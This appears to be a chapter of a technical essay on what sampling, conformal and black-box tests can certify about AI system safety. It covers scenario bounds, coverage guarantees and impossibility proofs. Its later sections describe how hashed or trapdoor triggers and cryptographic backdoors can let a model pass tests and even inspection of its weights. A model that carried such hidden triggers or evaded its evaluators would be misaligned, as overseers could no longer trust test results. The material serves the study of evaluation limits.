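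### Neural certificates and black-box systems

Engineers already use scenario bounds on small learned systems, particularly in control. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) study systems that move under random disturbances, such as a pendulum that a controller must swing upright. They train a neural certificate, a network that assigns a danger level to every state. The level must never be negative, must be at most 1 at the start and at least B in unsafe states, and must fall on average everywhere else until the system reaches its goal. If these conditions hold at every state, the system reaches the goal before entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/B.

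The first method checks every state by dividing the state space into cells and bounding the network's output over each cell. In five dimensions this took 342,208 cells and about 32 hours, and the method was not tried in higher dimensions. The second method samples states and refits only the last layer of the network, which makes the problem linear and therefore convex. With a million samples, it took 31 seconds in five dimensions and 94 seconds in ten. With confidence 1 − 10^-9, the conditions fail on at most 0.0056% of states in five dimensions and 0.013% in ten. The refit was necessary because the original network violated at least one sampled condition in every case study.

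In the ten-dimensional case, the fitted B corresponds to a success probability of 99.9994%. But this figure assumes that the conditions hold in every state, and the scenario bound allows them to fail in up to 0.013% of states. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In ten dimensions, a cube with 0.013% of the volume spans 41% of the range in every direction, so the system might have to pass through such a region on every run. The certificate would then give little assurance that the system arrives safely.

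Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) certify a more modest property without a model of the system in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*. They observe pairs of states, one before and one after a random disturbance, and fit a function whose value should show that the system remains inside a safe set. With confidence 1 − β, for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of safe states, the system stays safe for one more step with probability at least 1 − α₂.

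One method combines the simple scenario condition with Markov's inequality. If the sampled conditions fail for at most a fraction α₁α₂ of combinations of state and disturbance, then at most a fraction α₁ of states can have a risk above α₂. Setting both α₁ and α₂ to 1% therefore means ε must be 0.0001, which requires about 476,000 samples for a function with ten free parameters and β = 10^-6.

Wu and colleagues suggest applying the one-step bound again at each step, but concede that this doesn't cover every possible path. The main difficulty is that the tester samples states uniformly, while the system's own actions determine its later states. The system might move directly into the uncertified 1% and stay there until it fails. Repeating the bound is safe only if something prevents this.

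### Global robustness from local checks

An image classifier is locally robust at an image if no small change to that image alters its answer. Existing tools check one image at a time, but a developer wants to know about all images. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) combines such a tool, which it calls an oracle, with random sampling. For each sampled image, the method records the classifier's confidence and the robustness distance, which is the distance to the nearest altered image that the classifier answers differently. It then certifies statements such as "among images classified with confidence of at least 90%, at most 1% have a robustness distance below 0.02".

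The developer can choose both thresholds after seeing the samples, so the bound must hold for every pair of thresholds at once. For each pair, κ and ρ, Blohm and colleagues consider the set of images with confidence at least κ and robustness distance below ρ. They use an ε-net, a sample that includes at least one image from each of these sets that has probability at least ε. If the sample has no image in one of the sets, that set's probability is therefore below ε. Among images that reach confidence κ, the share with robustness distance below ρ is then less than ε/p_min, where p_min is a lower limit on the share of all images that reach confidence κ.

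The argument uses only two numbers per image, so the required sample size is the same for any network and any image resolution. With ε = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and an overall confidence of 99%, a bound of 1% requires 989,534 images. A single pair of thresholds chosen in advance would need about 46,000 images for the same ε, so the freedom to choose the thresholds later multiplies the required number of images by about 21.

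Blohm and colleagues tested the method in 230 runs on 40 networks that recognise handwritten digits or small photographs. They used the full 989,534 images with an oracle that searches for harmful changes, and 31,635 images with a slower oracle that proves that no harmful change exists nearby. The largest network had about 9.5 million weights, and certifying it took between 39 minutes and five hours on average. In 211 of the 230 runs, the guarantees held on separate test images for every confidence threshold.

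The other 19 runs are 8% of the total, although the method was supposed to fail at most 1% of the time. Blohm and colleagues attribute most of them to their samples. They didn't have a million real images, so they added random noise to a smaller set, and the result may not follow the distribution of the test images. Their theorem on distribution shift raises the bound to (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ) if the probabilities of any event under the two distributions differ by at most Λ. With the settings above, a Λ of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to 12%, and a Λ of 0.005 makes it exceed 100%.

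The certificate also depends on the choice of oracle. An oracle that searches for harmful changes can miss the closest one and report too large a distance, so the certificate covers only changes that this search would find. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reduces the computation needed for local checks by estimating the local risk carefully for some of the samples and using a linear model to predict it for the rest. The resulting robustness curve depends on how well the linear model fits.

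### From rarely to never

The results so far concern designs that rarely fail. Calafiore and Campi give an example where requiring that a design never fail changes the answer completely. In a monetary version of their example, a company needs a reserve of 1,000,000 in one scenario, which has a probability of one in a million, and no reserve otherwise. The smallest reserve that never falls short is 1,000,000, while the smallest that falls short with probability at most 0.1% is zero. A company that draws 13,809 scenarios has a 98.6% chance of missing the expensive one and setting aside nothing, and its certificate that the reserve falls short with probability at most 0.1% would still be correct.

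To rule out such surprises, a tester needs to know that severity can't change suddenly between tested inputs. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance between any two inputs. Suppose a tester knows L and has tested enough inputs that every allowed input lies within a distance r of a tested one. Then

true worst case ≤ highest tested severity + L × r.

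The bound holds because the worst input is within r of a tested input, and severity can rise by at most L × r between the two. It involves no reference distribution or β, and it holds against an attacker who picks the worst input on purpose.

The drawback is the number of tests. If an input consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, a grid with spacing 0.1 has 10^10 cells. Testing the centre of each cell, at a thousand tests a second, would take about 116 days. Every input is then within 0.05 of a tested point, if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. If L is 1 and severity runs from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.05 above the highest tested score. If L is 10, the gap is 0.5, and reducing it to 0.05 would require 10^20 tests. A handwritten digit in the standard format has 784 pixels, so a grid with spacing 0.1 would need 10^784 tests.

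Bounding the true worst case by random sampling also takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with dimension. Suppose 13,809 uniform samples certify that at most 0.1% of the ten-dimensional inputs score above the sampled maximum. Any cube with more than 0.1% of the volume must then contain an input that scores no higher than that maximum. Such a cube has sides of about 0.5, so this guarantees only that the true worst case is at most 0.5 × L above the sampled maximum. Reducing that distance from 0.5 to 0.05 would take about 10^14 samples, even more than the grid. Kong and colleagues note that several earlier methods for verifying control systems also need sample sizes that grow exponentially with dimension.

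Another obstacle is that a tester can't establish the constant L by sampling, because the steepest slope between tested inputs is only a lower bound on L, and a sudden jump could lie between them. With white-box access, a tester can get an upper bound on L by bounding how much each layer of a network stretches distances and multiplying the results. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) uses this method to train classifiers that abstain when robustness can't be certified, and notes that the bound may be loose enough to make them abstain more often than necessary. The looseness accumulates with depth. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, the bound is about a million, even if distances between real inputs never grow by close to that much. Wu and colleagues consider guarantees for the whole state space generally infeasible with only black-box access and no prior knowledge of L, so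 they settle for guarantees that cover one step and most states.

Some systems have other structure that can replace a Lipschitz constant. Samari and colleagues list monotonicity as one example in their survey. If a car's stopping distance always increases with its speed, a test at the highest allowed speed covers all lower speeds.

There is no comparable shortcut for prompts. The natural distance between two texts is the number of characters or words that differ, and a single change can turn a harmless request into a harmful one or complete a hidden trigger. With severity between 0 and 1, L is then at least 1 per edit. Any untested text is at least one edit away from every tested text, so the bound is at least the highest tested severity plus 1, which rules nothing out because severity cannot exceed 1. A useful cover would have to include every allowed text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000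 tokens (words or pieces of words) there are about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens.

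## Conformal methods and what their coverage promises

A developer can use samples to set a severity limit that the next prompt will probably not exceed, even though samples alone cannot bound the severity of the worst prompt. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for setting such limits. These methods work with any system, any distribution of prompts and any number of tests, as long as the tested prompts and the next one are exchangeable. But "99% coverage" can mean three different things, and the easiest to guarantee is much weaker than it sounds.

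### A limit from ranks

In split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, the developer chooses an error rate α, the accepted chance that the next score exceeds the limit. The developer then scores N fresh prompts (the calibration set) and takes the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the limit, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With N = 99 and α = 0.01, (N + 1)(1 − α) is 99, so the limit is the highest of the 99 scores.

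The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. When the next prompt's score is ranked with the 99 calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. It exceeds the limit only if it is the highest, which happens with probability 1 in 100. More generally, the new score is no higher than the k-th smallest of N calibration scores with probability at least k/(N + 1), and the rule picks the smallest k for which this fraction reaches 1 − α. Ties can only raise the coverage.

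Suppose the developer wants α = 0.005 from the same 99 tests. The limit would then be the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which doesn't exist, so the method sets the limit to infinity. No other method based on ranks can give a finite limit either, because the new score has a 1% chance of exceeding all 99. A finite limit requires α to be at least 1/(N + 1), so α = 0.001 takes at least 999 tests and α = 0.000001 takes at least 999,999. Extreme conformal prediction gets finite limits at smaller α by making assumptions about the tail.

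The limit can also vary from prompt to prompt. The developer can have a small model predict the severity of each answer before the system gives it, and use the actual severity minus the prediction as the score. Adding the resulting threshold to the prediction for a new prompt gives the limit for that prompt. The method is called "split" because the data used to train the predictor are kept separate from the calibration set.

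Most applications concern predictions rather than severity. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example of an image classifier whose score is one minus the probability it gives to the correct label. For a new image, the method outputs every label whose score is at or below the threshold, and this set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. They point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, although the sets are then useless.

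### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The 99% in the first example is an average over the next prompt and the random draw of the calibration set. Once the developer has drawn 99 prompts and set the limit, the limit's true coverage is a fixed number, which could be 99.9% or 96%.

To find how this number varies, replace each calibration score by the share of all prompts that score no higher. For continuous scores and i.i.d. prompts, these shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true coverage of the limit is the k-th smallest of N such numbers, which follows the Beta(k, N + 1 − k) distribution. When the limit is the sample maximum, coverage is at most 1 − ε only if all N numbers are, so

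P(coverage ≤ 1 − ε) = (1 − ε)^N.

This is the same as the zero-failure formula and the scenario bound for one variable. With 99 tests, coverage is below 99% in about 37% of draws (0.99^99). Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, derived the general binomial version and connected it to the older statistical theory of tolerance regions.

A developer who wants 99% coverage with 95% confidence can run the same method with a smaller α. For example, the developer can use the maximum of 299 calibration scores as the threshold. The average error rate is then 1/300, a third of the 1% that the developer certifies.

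Both statements concern a single next prompt. For n future prompts, the ranking argument gives a chance of at most n/(N + n) that any of their scores exceeds the sample maximum, because each of the N + n scores is equally likely to be the highest. The table applies the three calculations to the sample maximum.

| Tests N | Average chance that the next prompt exceeds it | 95% limit on that chance, given the tests | Chance that any of the next 1,000 prompts exceeds it |
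|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 3.0% | 91% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.30% | 50% |
| 2,999 | 0.033% | 0.10% | 25% |
| 19,000 | 0.005% | 0.016% | 5% |

The 95% limits require i.i.d. prompts, while the averages require only exchangeability. Suppose a system accepts exactly 100 prompts, all with different scores. The tester draws 99 of them without replacement, and a user then sends the remaining one. The average coverage is 99%, as it should be. But the tester's draw determines which prompt remains, so coverage after that draw is zero if the remaining prompt is the worst one and 100% otherwise. Coverage is zero in 1% of draws, whereas the Beta formula would put the chance of coverage below 50% at about 10^-30.

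Fitting the score on the calibration data can cause a similar failure, even when the data are i.i.d. Full conformal prediction does this, since it uses all the data for both fitting and calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which full conformal prediction has zero coverage on roughly a fraction α of datasets. The score is artificial, and they expect ordinary scores to behave better, but no general theorem rules out such failures.

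### The same bound from two fields

Conformal prediction comes from statistics and the scenario approach from control engineering. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, applied both to the same problem and got the same answer. A reachable tube is the set of starting states from which a system will end up somewhere unsafe despite the best possible control. In one of their examples, three simulated cars must not collide. The state has nine dimensions, too many to compute the tube on a grid, so a neural network approximates it.

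To check a network that marks a region of states as safe, one can draw N states from that region, simulate each under the learned controller, and count the k that end in a collision. The scenario approach then bounds the unsafe fraction of the region by the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for k failures in N tests. The conformal argument shows that the safe fraction follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, or a more favourable one. The lower confidence limit from this Beta distribution gives the same bound.

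They then prove that the match is general. The split conformal limit is the solution to a scenario problem with one variable, which is to find the lowest number that no remaining calibration score exceeds after the ⌊(N + 1)α⌋ − 1 highest scores are discarded. The proof does not extend to designs with several variables, such as the sloping severity limit, whose bound also depends on the number of support constraints.

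In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated states were unsafe, which certifies with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region is safe. An earlier method by Lin and Bansal could certify only regions with no observed failures. Tolerating some failures, and so accepting 99.974% safety instead of 99.999%, made the certified region about 45% larger. The usual correction for selecting among candidate regions barely weakens the guarantee here, because that comparison set β, the error probability allowed for each region, to 10^-16. Even with a million candidates, the total error probability would be at most 10^-10.

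### How every dangerous input can fail

Suppose 0.5% of a system's prompts ask for help with weapons. Every answer to these prompts has severity 1, and every other answer has severity 0. A developer with 9,999 tests and α = 0.01 takes the 9,900th smallest score as the limit. The tests include about 50 weapons prompts, but the rule leaves out the 99 highest scores, so the limit is almost certainly 0. A limit of 0 covers 99.5% of prompts, more than the 99% the developer asked for, but the answer to every weapons prompt exceeds it.

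More tests would make this outcome more likely. With 99 tests, the limit is the sample maximum, and there is a 39% chance that the sample includes a weapons prompt, which raises the limit to 1. The guarantee holds in all these cases because it only restricts the total share of prompts above the limit, and the weapons prompts fit within that share. Barber and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

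Coverage for each input would prevent this. It requires that, for every prompt separately, the severity of a sampled answer stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − α. If failure means exceeding the limit, this is the same as requiring every prompt's query risk to be at most α.

Vovk, adapting a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can usefully guarantee coverage at each individual input when inputs are continuous, without further assumptions. Suppose we change the system only in a tiny region around an input x, such as an image with continuous pixel values, so that every answer there has severity 1. If the region is small enough, the N samples almost certainly miss it, and the method computes the same limit as before. But the guarantee must also hold for the changed system, so the limit at x must already have been 1 with probability at least 1 − α for the original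 system. The argument applies to almost every x. For outcomes without a maximum, the prediction intervals have infinite expected length.

A trivial method satisfies the requirement without using the data. It allows every outcome with probability 1 − α and none otherwise.

Text prompts are discrete, so an individual prompt can have positive probability, and the theorem does not rule out a coverage guarantee for such a prompt. The tester can sample many answers to one prompt and calibrate on those alone. At α = 0.01 this requires at least 99 answers per prompt, which is feasible for a short list of prompts but not for every prompt a user could send.

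### Coverage for groups of inputs

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − α within every group of inputs that makes up at least a fraction δ of the total. Running the ordinary method with error rate αδ is enough to meet it, because if more than a fraction α of such a group failed, more than αδ of all inputs would fail. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of inputs, this approach needs overall coverage of 99.5%.

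Their main theorem shows that for continuous inputs, no method can produce prediction intervals that are much shorter on average. In the weapons example, the developer would need an error rate of α = 0.01 within any group that makes up at least 0.5% of prompts. The overall error rate is then 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, which takes at least 19,999 tests.

A developer who knows which group to worry about needs far fewer tests. Angelopoulos and Bates describe running the method separately for each group. The developer could calibrate one limit on 99 weapons prompts and another on 99 other prompts, and each group would have at least 99% coverage. This works for any list of groups that divides up the inputs, if each group has enough tests, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for a dangerous group that nobody listed. Listing every possible group would not solve this. Barber and colleagues show that,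 for guarantees based on exchangeability, the earlier obstacle returns once the groups are varied enough to separate almost any 2N + 2 inputs in every possible way.

Researchers have since tried other compromises. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions one that gets approximate coverage for individual inputs by assuming that the scores follow a mixture distribution. The paper also lists similar impossibility results for inferring the mean or median outcome at a given input.

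### From coverage to average loss

Coverage counts every score above the limit as one error, however far above it lies. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the approach to losses that vary in size. The developer has a setting λ that makes the system more or less cautious, and a loss that never exceeds B and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The method chooses the most permissive setting for which

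(L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ) + B) / (N + 1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on the i-th calibration case. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

B stands in for the unknown loss on the new case. Using the real loss instead would give an equally or more permissive setting. At that setting, the average loss over all N + 1 cases is at most α, and each case is equally likely to be the new one, so the new case's expected loss is at most α. The setting the method actually chose is at least as cautious, so its expected loss is no higher.

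For example, a developer might refuse prompts that a filter flags as suspicious, and define the loss as the severity of the answer, or zero for a refusal. With 999 tests, α = 0.01 and B = 1, the total severity over the calibration set can be at most 9. Nine answers of severity 1 would be acceptable, and so would 90 of severity 0.1. A developer who cares about catastrophic answers should therefore give them a much larger loss, but this raises B and the number of tests needed. If the worst answer has a loss of 1,000, any useful filter setting with α = 0.01 requires at least 99,999 tests.

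The guarantee from conformal risk control, like ordinary conformal coverage, is an average over calibration sets. Learn-then-Test instead gives a certificate with an explicit confidence level, and it doesn't require the loss to fall as the system becomes more cautious. For each candidate setting, the developer tests the hypothesis that its expected loss is too high. The p-value is the largest probability of seeing results at least as good as the observed ones if that hypothesis is true. A correction for multiple tests keeps the chance of wrongly approving any setting below β. With a pass-or-fail loss and a single setting, the calculation reduces to the Clopper–Pearson limit. Jawad and colleagues use the same structure when they divide the error allowance equally among 20 guardrail instructions.

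When the settings have a natural order, the developer can use fixed-sequence testing instead of dividing β among them. The developer tests the settings in order, starting with the most cautious, each at the full level β, and stops at the first that fails. A bad setting can be approved only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most β.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) applies Learn-then-Test to language models. The procedure repeatedly samples answers to a prompt, drops those that look poor or repeat earlier ones, and stops once a confidence score for the collection is high enough. Calibration sets the thresholds for these three decisions. For a chest X-ray, the guarantee is that, with high probability, the collection contains at least one acceptable report. It does not limit how bad the other reports can be, so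 it is nearly the opposite of a worst-case guarantee.

### When a target is out of reach

Before calibrating anything, a developer can check whether the target is achievable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers a model that either answers or abstains. Let μ be its average loss if it answers everything, M the largest possible loss, and p the share of inputs it answers. If the average loss among the answers is at most α, then

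μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p),

because the inputs it skips have a loss of at most M each. Rearranging gives the abstention floor:

share of inputs skipped ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

With M = 1 and a 10% target, a 72-billion-parameter model with a 24% error rate at finding names in news text must skip at least 15.6% of inputs. A 3-billion-parameter model with a 42% error rate must skip at least 35.6%. More calibration data cannot lower these minimums, because the inequality holds even if the developer knows the distribution exactly.

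When failures are rare, the minimum refusal rate is low, but reaching it requires a confidence score that reliably identifies failing prompts. A system that fails on 0.2% of prompts could meet a 0.1% target by refusing about 0.1% of them, if it refused only failing prompts. If the score carried no information, refusing prompts would leave the failure rate among the rest unchanged, and the system would have to refuse everything. Kotte's best general-purpose score, agreement among repeated answers, ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 81% of the time on question answering and 60% on science and maths questions, compared with 50% by chance.

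Kotte tested six open-weight models on eight datasets for extracting names, filling in structured records, answering questions and choosing between options. Combining these with up to six confidence scores and four risk targets from 5% to 20% gave 716 configurations. Despite the study's title, its guarantee has the nested form of Learn-then-Test, with 90% confidence and fixed-sequence testing. The study compared three bounds on the average loss, including Hoeffding's, which uses only the range of the loss, and the empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses its observed variance.

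In the third method, a tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, case by case, that the loss will be below α. If the true average loss is α or more, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. Reaching 10 therefore certifies with 90% confidence that the average loss is below α.

| Method | Certified, out of 716 | Target missed on test data, main split | Target missed, five splits | Error-free answers needed for a 0.1% target |
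|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 | 0 | 1 of 261 | about 1.5 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 | 0 | 1 of 361 | about 7,000 |
| Betting | 80 | 0 | 1 of 409 | at least about 4,600 |

The last column follows from the formulas and matters most at low failure rates. The exact binomial test needs only 2,302 error-free answers for the same confidence, so a developer with a pass-or-fail loss has little reason to use Hoeffding's bound when failures are rare.

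Most of the certified configurations were easy. The record-filling task had an average loss of 3%, and the models could usually meet its targets without abstaining. On the hardest question-answering dataset, where the average loss was 80%, no method certified anything, even at a 20% target.

The certificates failed much less often than the permitted 10%, partly because the bounds are loose. A tighter bound that Kotte also tried missed its target in 6 of 479 cases. The configurations also share datasets, and several confidence scores rate the same answers, so 409 certificates provide less evidence than 409 independent trials would. In all these results, the test data came from the same dataset as the calibration data. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, the models missed a 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. Weighted, online and robust variants of conformal prediction are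 designed to handle such shifts.

### Factual claims and uneven guarantees

A language model's answer often mixes true and false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto proposed splitting each answer into claims, scoring the model's confidence in each, and deleting claims that score below a threshold. For each calibration answer, they find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, then use split conformal prediction to combine these thresholds into one for new answers. With α = 0.1, at least 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim, on average over prompts.

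Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, checked how evenly errors are spread. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for short biographies of 8,516 people on Wikipedia and counted a filtered biography as a failure if more than three false claims remained. When they used one threshold for everyone, the failure rate varied with the popularity of the person's page, and answers were less reliable on subjects that the training data probably covered poorly. Pages with fewer than 100 views in a month made up only 1.5% of the data, so a 90% average guarantee could hold even if every biography in that group failed.

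Their method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on features of the prompt. For any finite list of groups chosen in advance, it achieves the target coverage within each group, even if the groups overlap, again on average over calibration sets. In the biography test, coverage stayed close to the target at every level of popularity because the filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

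Filtering can remove most of an answer. On medical questions, with a 90% target, the filter kept an average of 24% of claims when it used a standard confidence score and 39% when it used a score trained for the purpose. Cherian and colleagues therefore also let the guaranteed probability vary, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims. For a question about the shingles vaccine, the filter kept almost the whole answer but guaranteed only a 63% chance that it contained no false claim. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed frequencies.

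These frequencies depend on the judge. In the medical experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and decided whether a reference answer supported each claim. The reference answers were often written by a language model too. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with the reference as judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and a medical error that also appears in the reference would count as a true claim.

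## Proofs of what black-box tests cannot show

Every certificate so far allows some inputs to fail. A tester who has not tried every prompt cannot rule out such failures, however the prompts are chosen. Suppose a system accepts M different prompts and answers all of them harmlessly. For any prompt x, a second system could give the same answers except on x, where it reveals a password. A tester who has not tried x gets identical answers from both systems and so must draw the same conclusion about both. Unless the tester has tried all M prompts, any upper bound on the worst case that holds for every system must therefore allow for the password.

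Letting the tester be wrong occasionally hardly helps. Say the tester asks q questions, choosing each in the light of earlier answers, and then either certifies that no prompt fails or certifies nothing. Let c be the chance of certifying the harmless system. If x is equally likely to be any prompt, the questions include it with probability at most q/M, and otherwise the tester acts exactly as with the harmless system. Averaged over x, the tester therefore certifies the faulty system with probability at least c − q/M. If this must not exceed β, then

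c ≤ β + q/M.

With a million prompts, 3,000 questions and β = 5%, the tester can certify a perfectly safe system at most 5.3% of the time. A tester who asked no questions and issued certificates at random could certify it 5% of the time.

This argument does not apply to sampling certificates, because they bound the probability of failure, which is only 1/M in the second system if all prompts are equally likely. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), a study of models that hold a secret, also separates bounding how often leaks occur from certifying that no permitted prompt leaks the secret. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) expresses the same limit in terms of identifiability, since finite tests can identify a class of models that behave alike on the tests but not which member of the class the tester has.

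The escape also depends on the developer fixing the system before the tester draws the tests. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, drops that assumption, since a model trained on much of the internet may have seen the test set. A model that has memorised the safe answer to every test prompt could fail on all the others, so passing every test doesn't even bound the average failure rate. Talwar proves that an evaluator who sees only the outputs on such a test set can estimate average scores accurately only when a limited number of inputs make up nearly all the traffic. If 1,000 prompts account for 99% of traffic and the tester tries them all, the model can hide failures in at most 1% of it, whatever it has memorised. Talwar cites a Reddit dataset in which 10,000 words make up nearly 93% of word occurrences. This is encouraging for testing a speech synthesiser word by word, but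 whole prompts vary far more than single words.

### Rare in testing, common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how badly a tester can misjudge a system's average loss in deployment. In the paper's model, some inputs are triggers, and on all other inputs the unsafe system behaves exactly like a safe one. An input is a trigger with probability at most ε in testing and at least δ in deployment. If the system fails on exactly the triggers, its failure probability under the reference distribution is at most ε. Losses lie between 0 and 1, L is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs, and m is the number of tests.

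A passive tester draws m independent inputs from the test distribution. Srivastava proves that, for any rule that turns the results into an estimate, the average error on at least one of the two systems is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof uses the two-point method. The average deployment losses of the two systems differ by at least δL. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the m tests hits a trigger, and both systems give the same results. The tester must then give the same estimate for both, so the estimate is off by at least δL/2 for at least one of them. If the losses differ by exactly δL, guessing the midpoint gives an error of δL/2 for both. The constant in the theorem is 1/4 because the proof first converts the estimate into a yes-or-no decision; adding the two errors directly would improve it to 1/2.

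For the toy system whose bad prompt spreads from a forum, ε is one in a million and δ is 1%. With L = 1 and 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.0025, so a tester's estimate must be off by at least a quarter of a percentage point, on average, for at least one of two systems: this one or a harmless one.

Most of this comes from δ. If deployment followed the test distribution, δ would equal ε, and the bound could never exceed about L/(11m), or 0.00003 for 3,000 tests. If every deployment input were a trigger and ε stayed at one in a million, the bound would be almost 0.25. So I read the theorem as a result about distribution shift at least as much as about sample size. Srivastava's examples fit this reading. They include a language model tested on text with little toxic language and then used by people who write toxic text, and a car rarely tested in snow and then driven by someone who lives in a snowy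 place. In both cases, a tester with samples from deployment could go back to the binomial bounds.

Srivastava also calculates how many tests are needed to catch a trigger. For ε = 0.001, the first trigger turns up after 1,000 independent tests on average, and a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 2,995 tests, the same number as a 0.1% certificate. The paper's theorem states that at least ln(1/η)/ε tests are required, where η is the permitted chance of missing every trigger, which gives 2,996. But the proof uses the inequality (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−mε), which shows that this many tests are sufficient, not that they are necessary. The formula gives one test too many here, and also for ε = 0.5, where it gives six but five are enough.

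### Testers who choose their questions

An adaptive tester can send any input at all and learn from the answers. To defeat such a tester, Srivastava hides the triggers with a hash function, a rule that assigns each input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. Inputs with numbers below ε are triggers. The rule comes from a family in which the numbers for any m inputs are independent, so earlier answers give no clue about the next input. Each new query hits a trigger with probability ε however the tester picks it, and m queries hit one with probability at most mε. A tester who does well against every possible hash must also do well against a random one, so the difficulty of the random case carries over to the worst case. For at least one system, the average error is at least

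(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound is small whenever ε is. With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and 125 queries, it is about 0.0002, and at 1,000 queries it reaches zero. The larger δ can't replace ε, because a randomly drawn trigger set has an average probability of ε under every distribution, including the deployment distribution. The abstract in the online listing of Srivastava's paper gives δL/16 for adaptive testers, but the full text proves only the version with ε. The theorem also needs deployment traffic to cover a large number of inputs, a condition that the abstract mentions but the theorem omits. If every user sent the same prompt, a tester who tried it would know the deployment loss exactly.

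With hashed triggers, a tester learns nothing about where the triggers are until the first hit, so m different queries all miss with probability exactly (1 − ε)^m. At ε = 0.001, even the best tester needs 2,995 queries for a 95% chance of a hit. This applies to triggers with no pattern, but real failures often share a pattern that a tester can exploit. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems don't show that ordinary trained models contain such patternless triggers.

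Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much a test record with no failures should shift the odds between two failure rates, one half the other. After 520 clean prompts, the odds of a 0.1% rate against a 0.05% rate fall only to 0.77 times their initial value. If the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean tests can't halve the odds.

In Kaur's framework, a skilled attack team can do much better than random testing. Suppose a team's attack would succeed against an unacceptably risky system 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed attack then cuts the odds that the system is unacceptably risky by a factor of nine. In the 0.1% example, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean random prompts. But the team can measure the 90% rate only on systems whose flaws it already knows about, and a patternless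 trigger may not resemble any of those flaws. Kaur says the most important open question for these results is how well adaptive search finds rare failures.

### Triggers that need a key

To get a large gap between ε and δ against adaptive testers, Srivastava gives the deployment side a secret key, called a trapdoor. Each input now has two parts, x and π, each n bits long, and is a trigger if f(π) = x. The function f is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without the key. A random test input is a trigger with probability 2^(−n). In deployment, the key holder can find a matching π for every x, so every input can be a trigger and δ = 1. A tester with a feasible amount of computing can do hardly better than chance at telling the safe system from the unsafe one, however many queries it makes within that limit.

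The proof requires that the tester be unable to compute f at all. Otherwise the tester could pick any π, compute x = f(π) and send the pair. This requirement is a strong assumption, because cryptographers normally let everyone compute such functions in the forward direction.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already avoided the problem with digital signatures. Only the owner of a private key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company adds a signature check that reads part of each application as a message and a few insignificant digits as a possible signature. A valid signature makes the classifier approve the loan, so the company can sell applicants the digits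 they need.

The bank would have to forge a digital signature to find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This is true even if the bank has the complete code, and seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help it make new ones. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist.

The bank's sampling certificates are still correct. Valid signatures have negligible probability among ordinary applications, so a test on random applications accurately measures the failure rate on ordinary applications. But the bank has no protection against an applicant who has bought the digits, and certifying a lower failure rate would not help.

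### What an inspection of the weights can miss

An expert with the code might notice the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues do not hide it. Their second construction can withstand inspection. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random, where the trainer trains only the output layer. The dishonest trainer draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction, the key, built into it. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Adding the key to an input flips its classification. In this construction, a single altered input reveals the key to anyone who compares it with the original.

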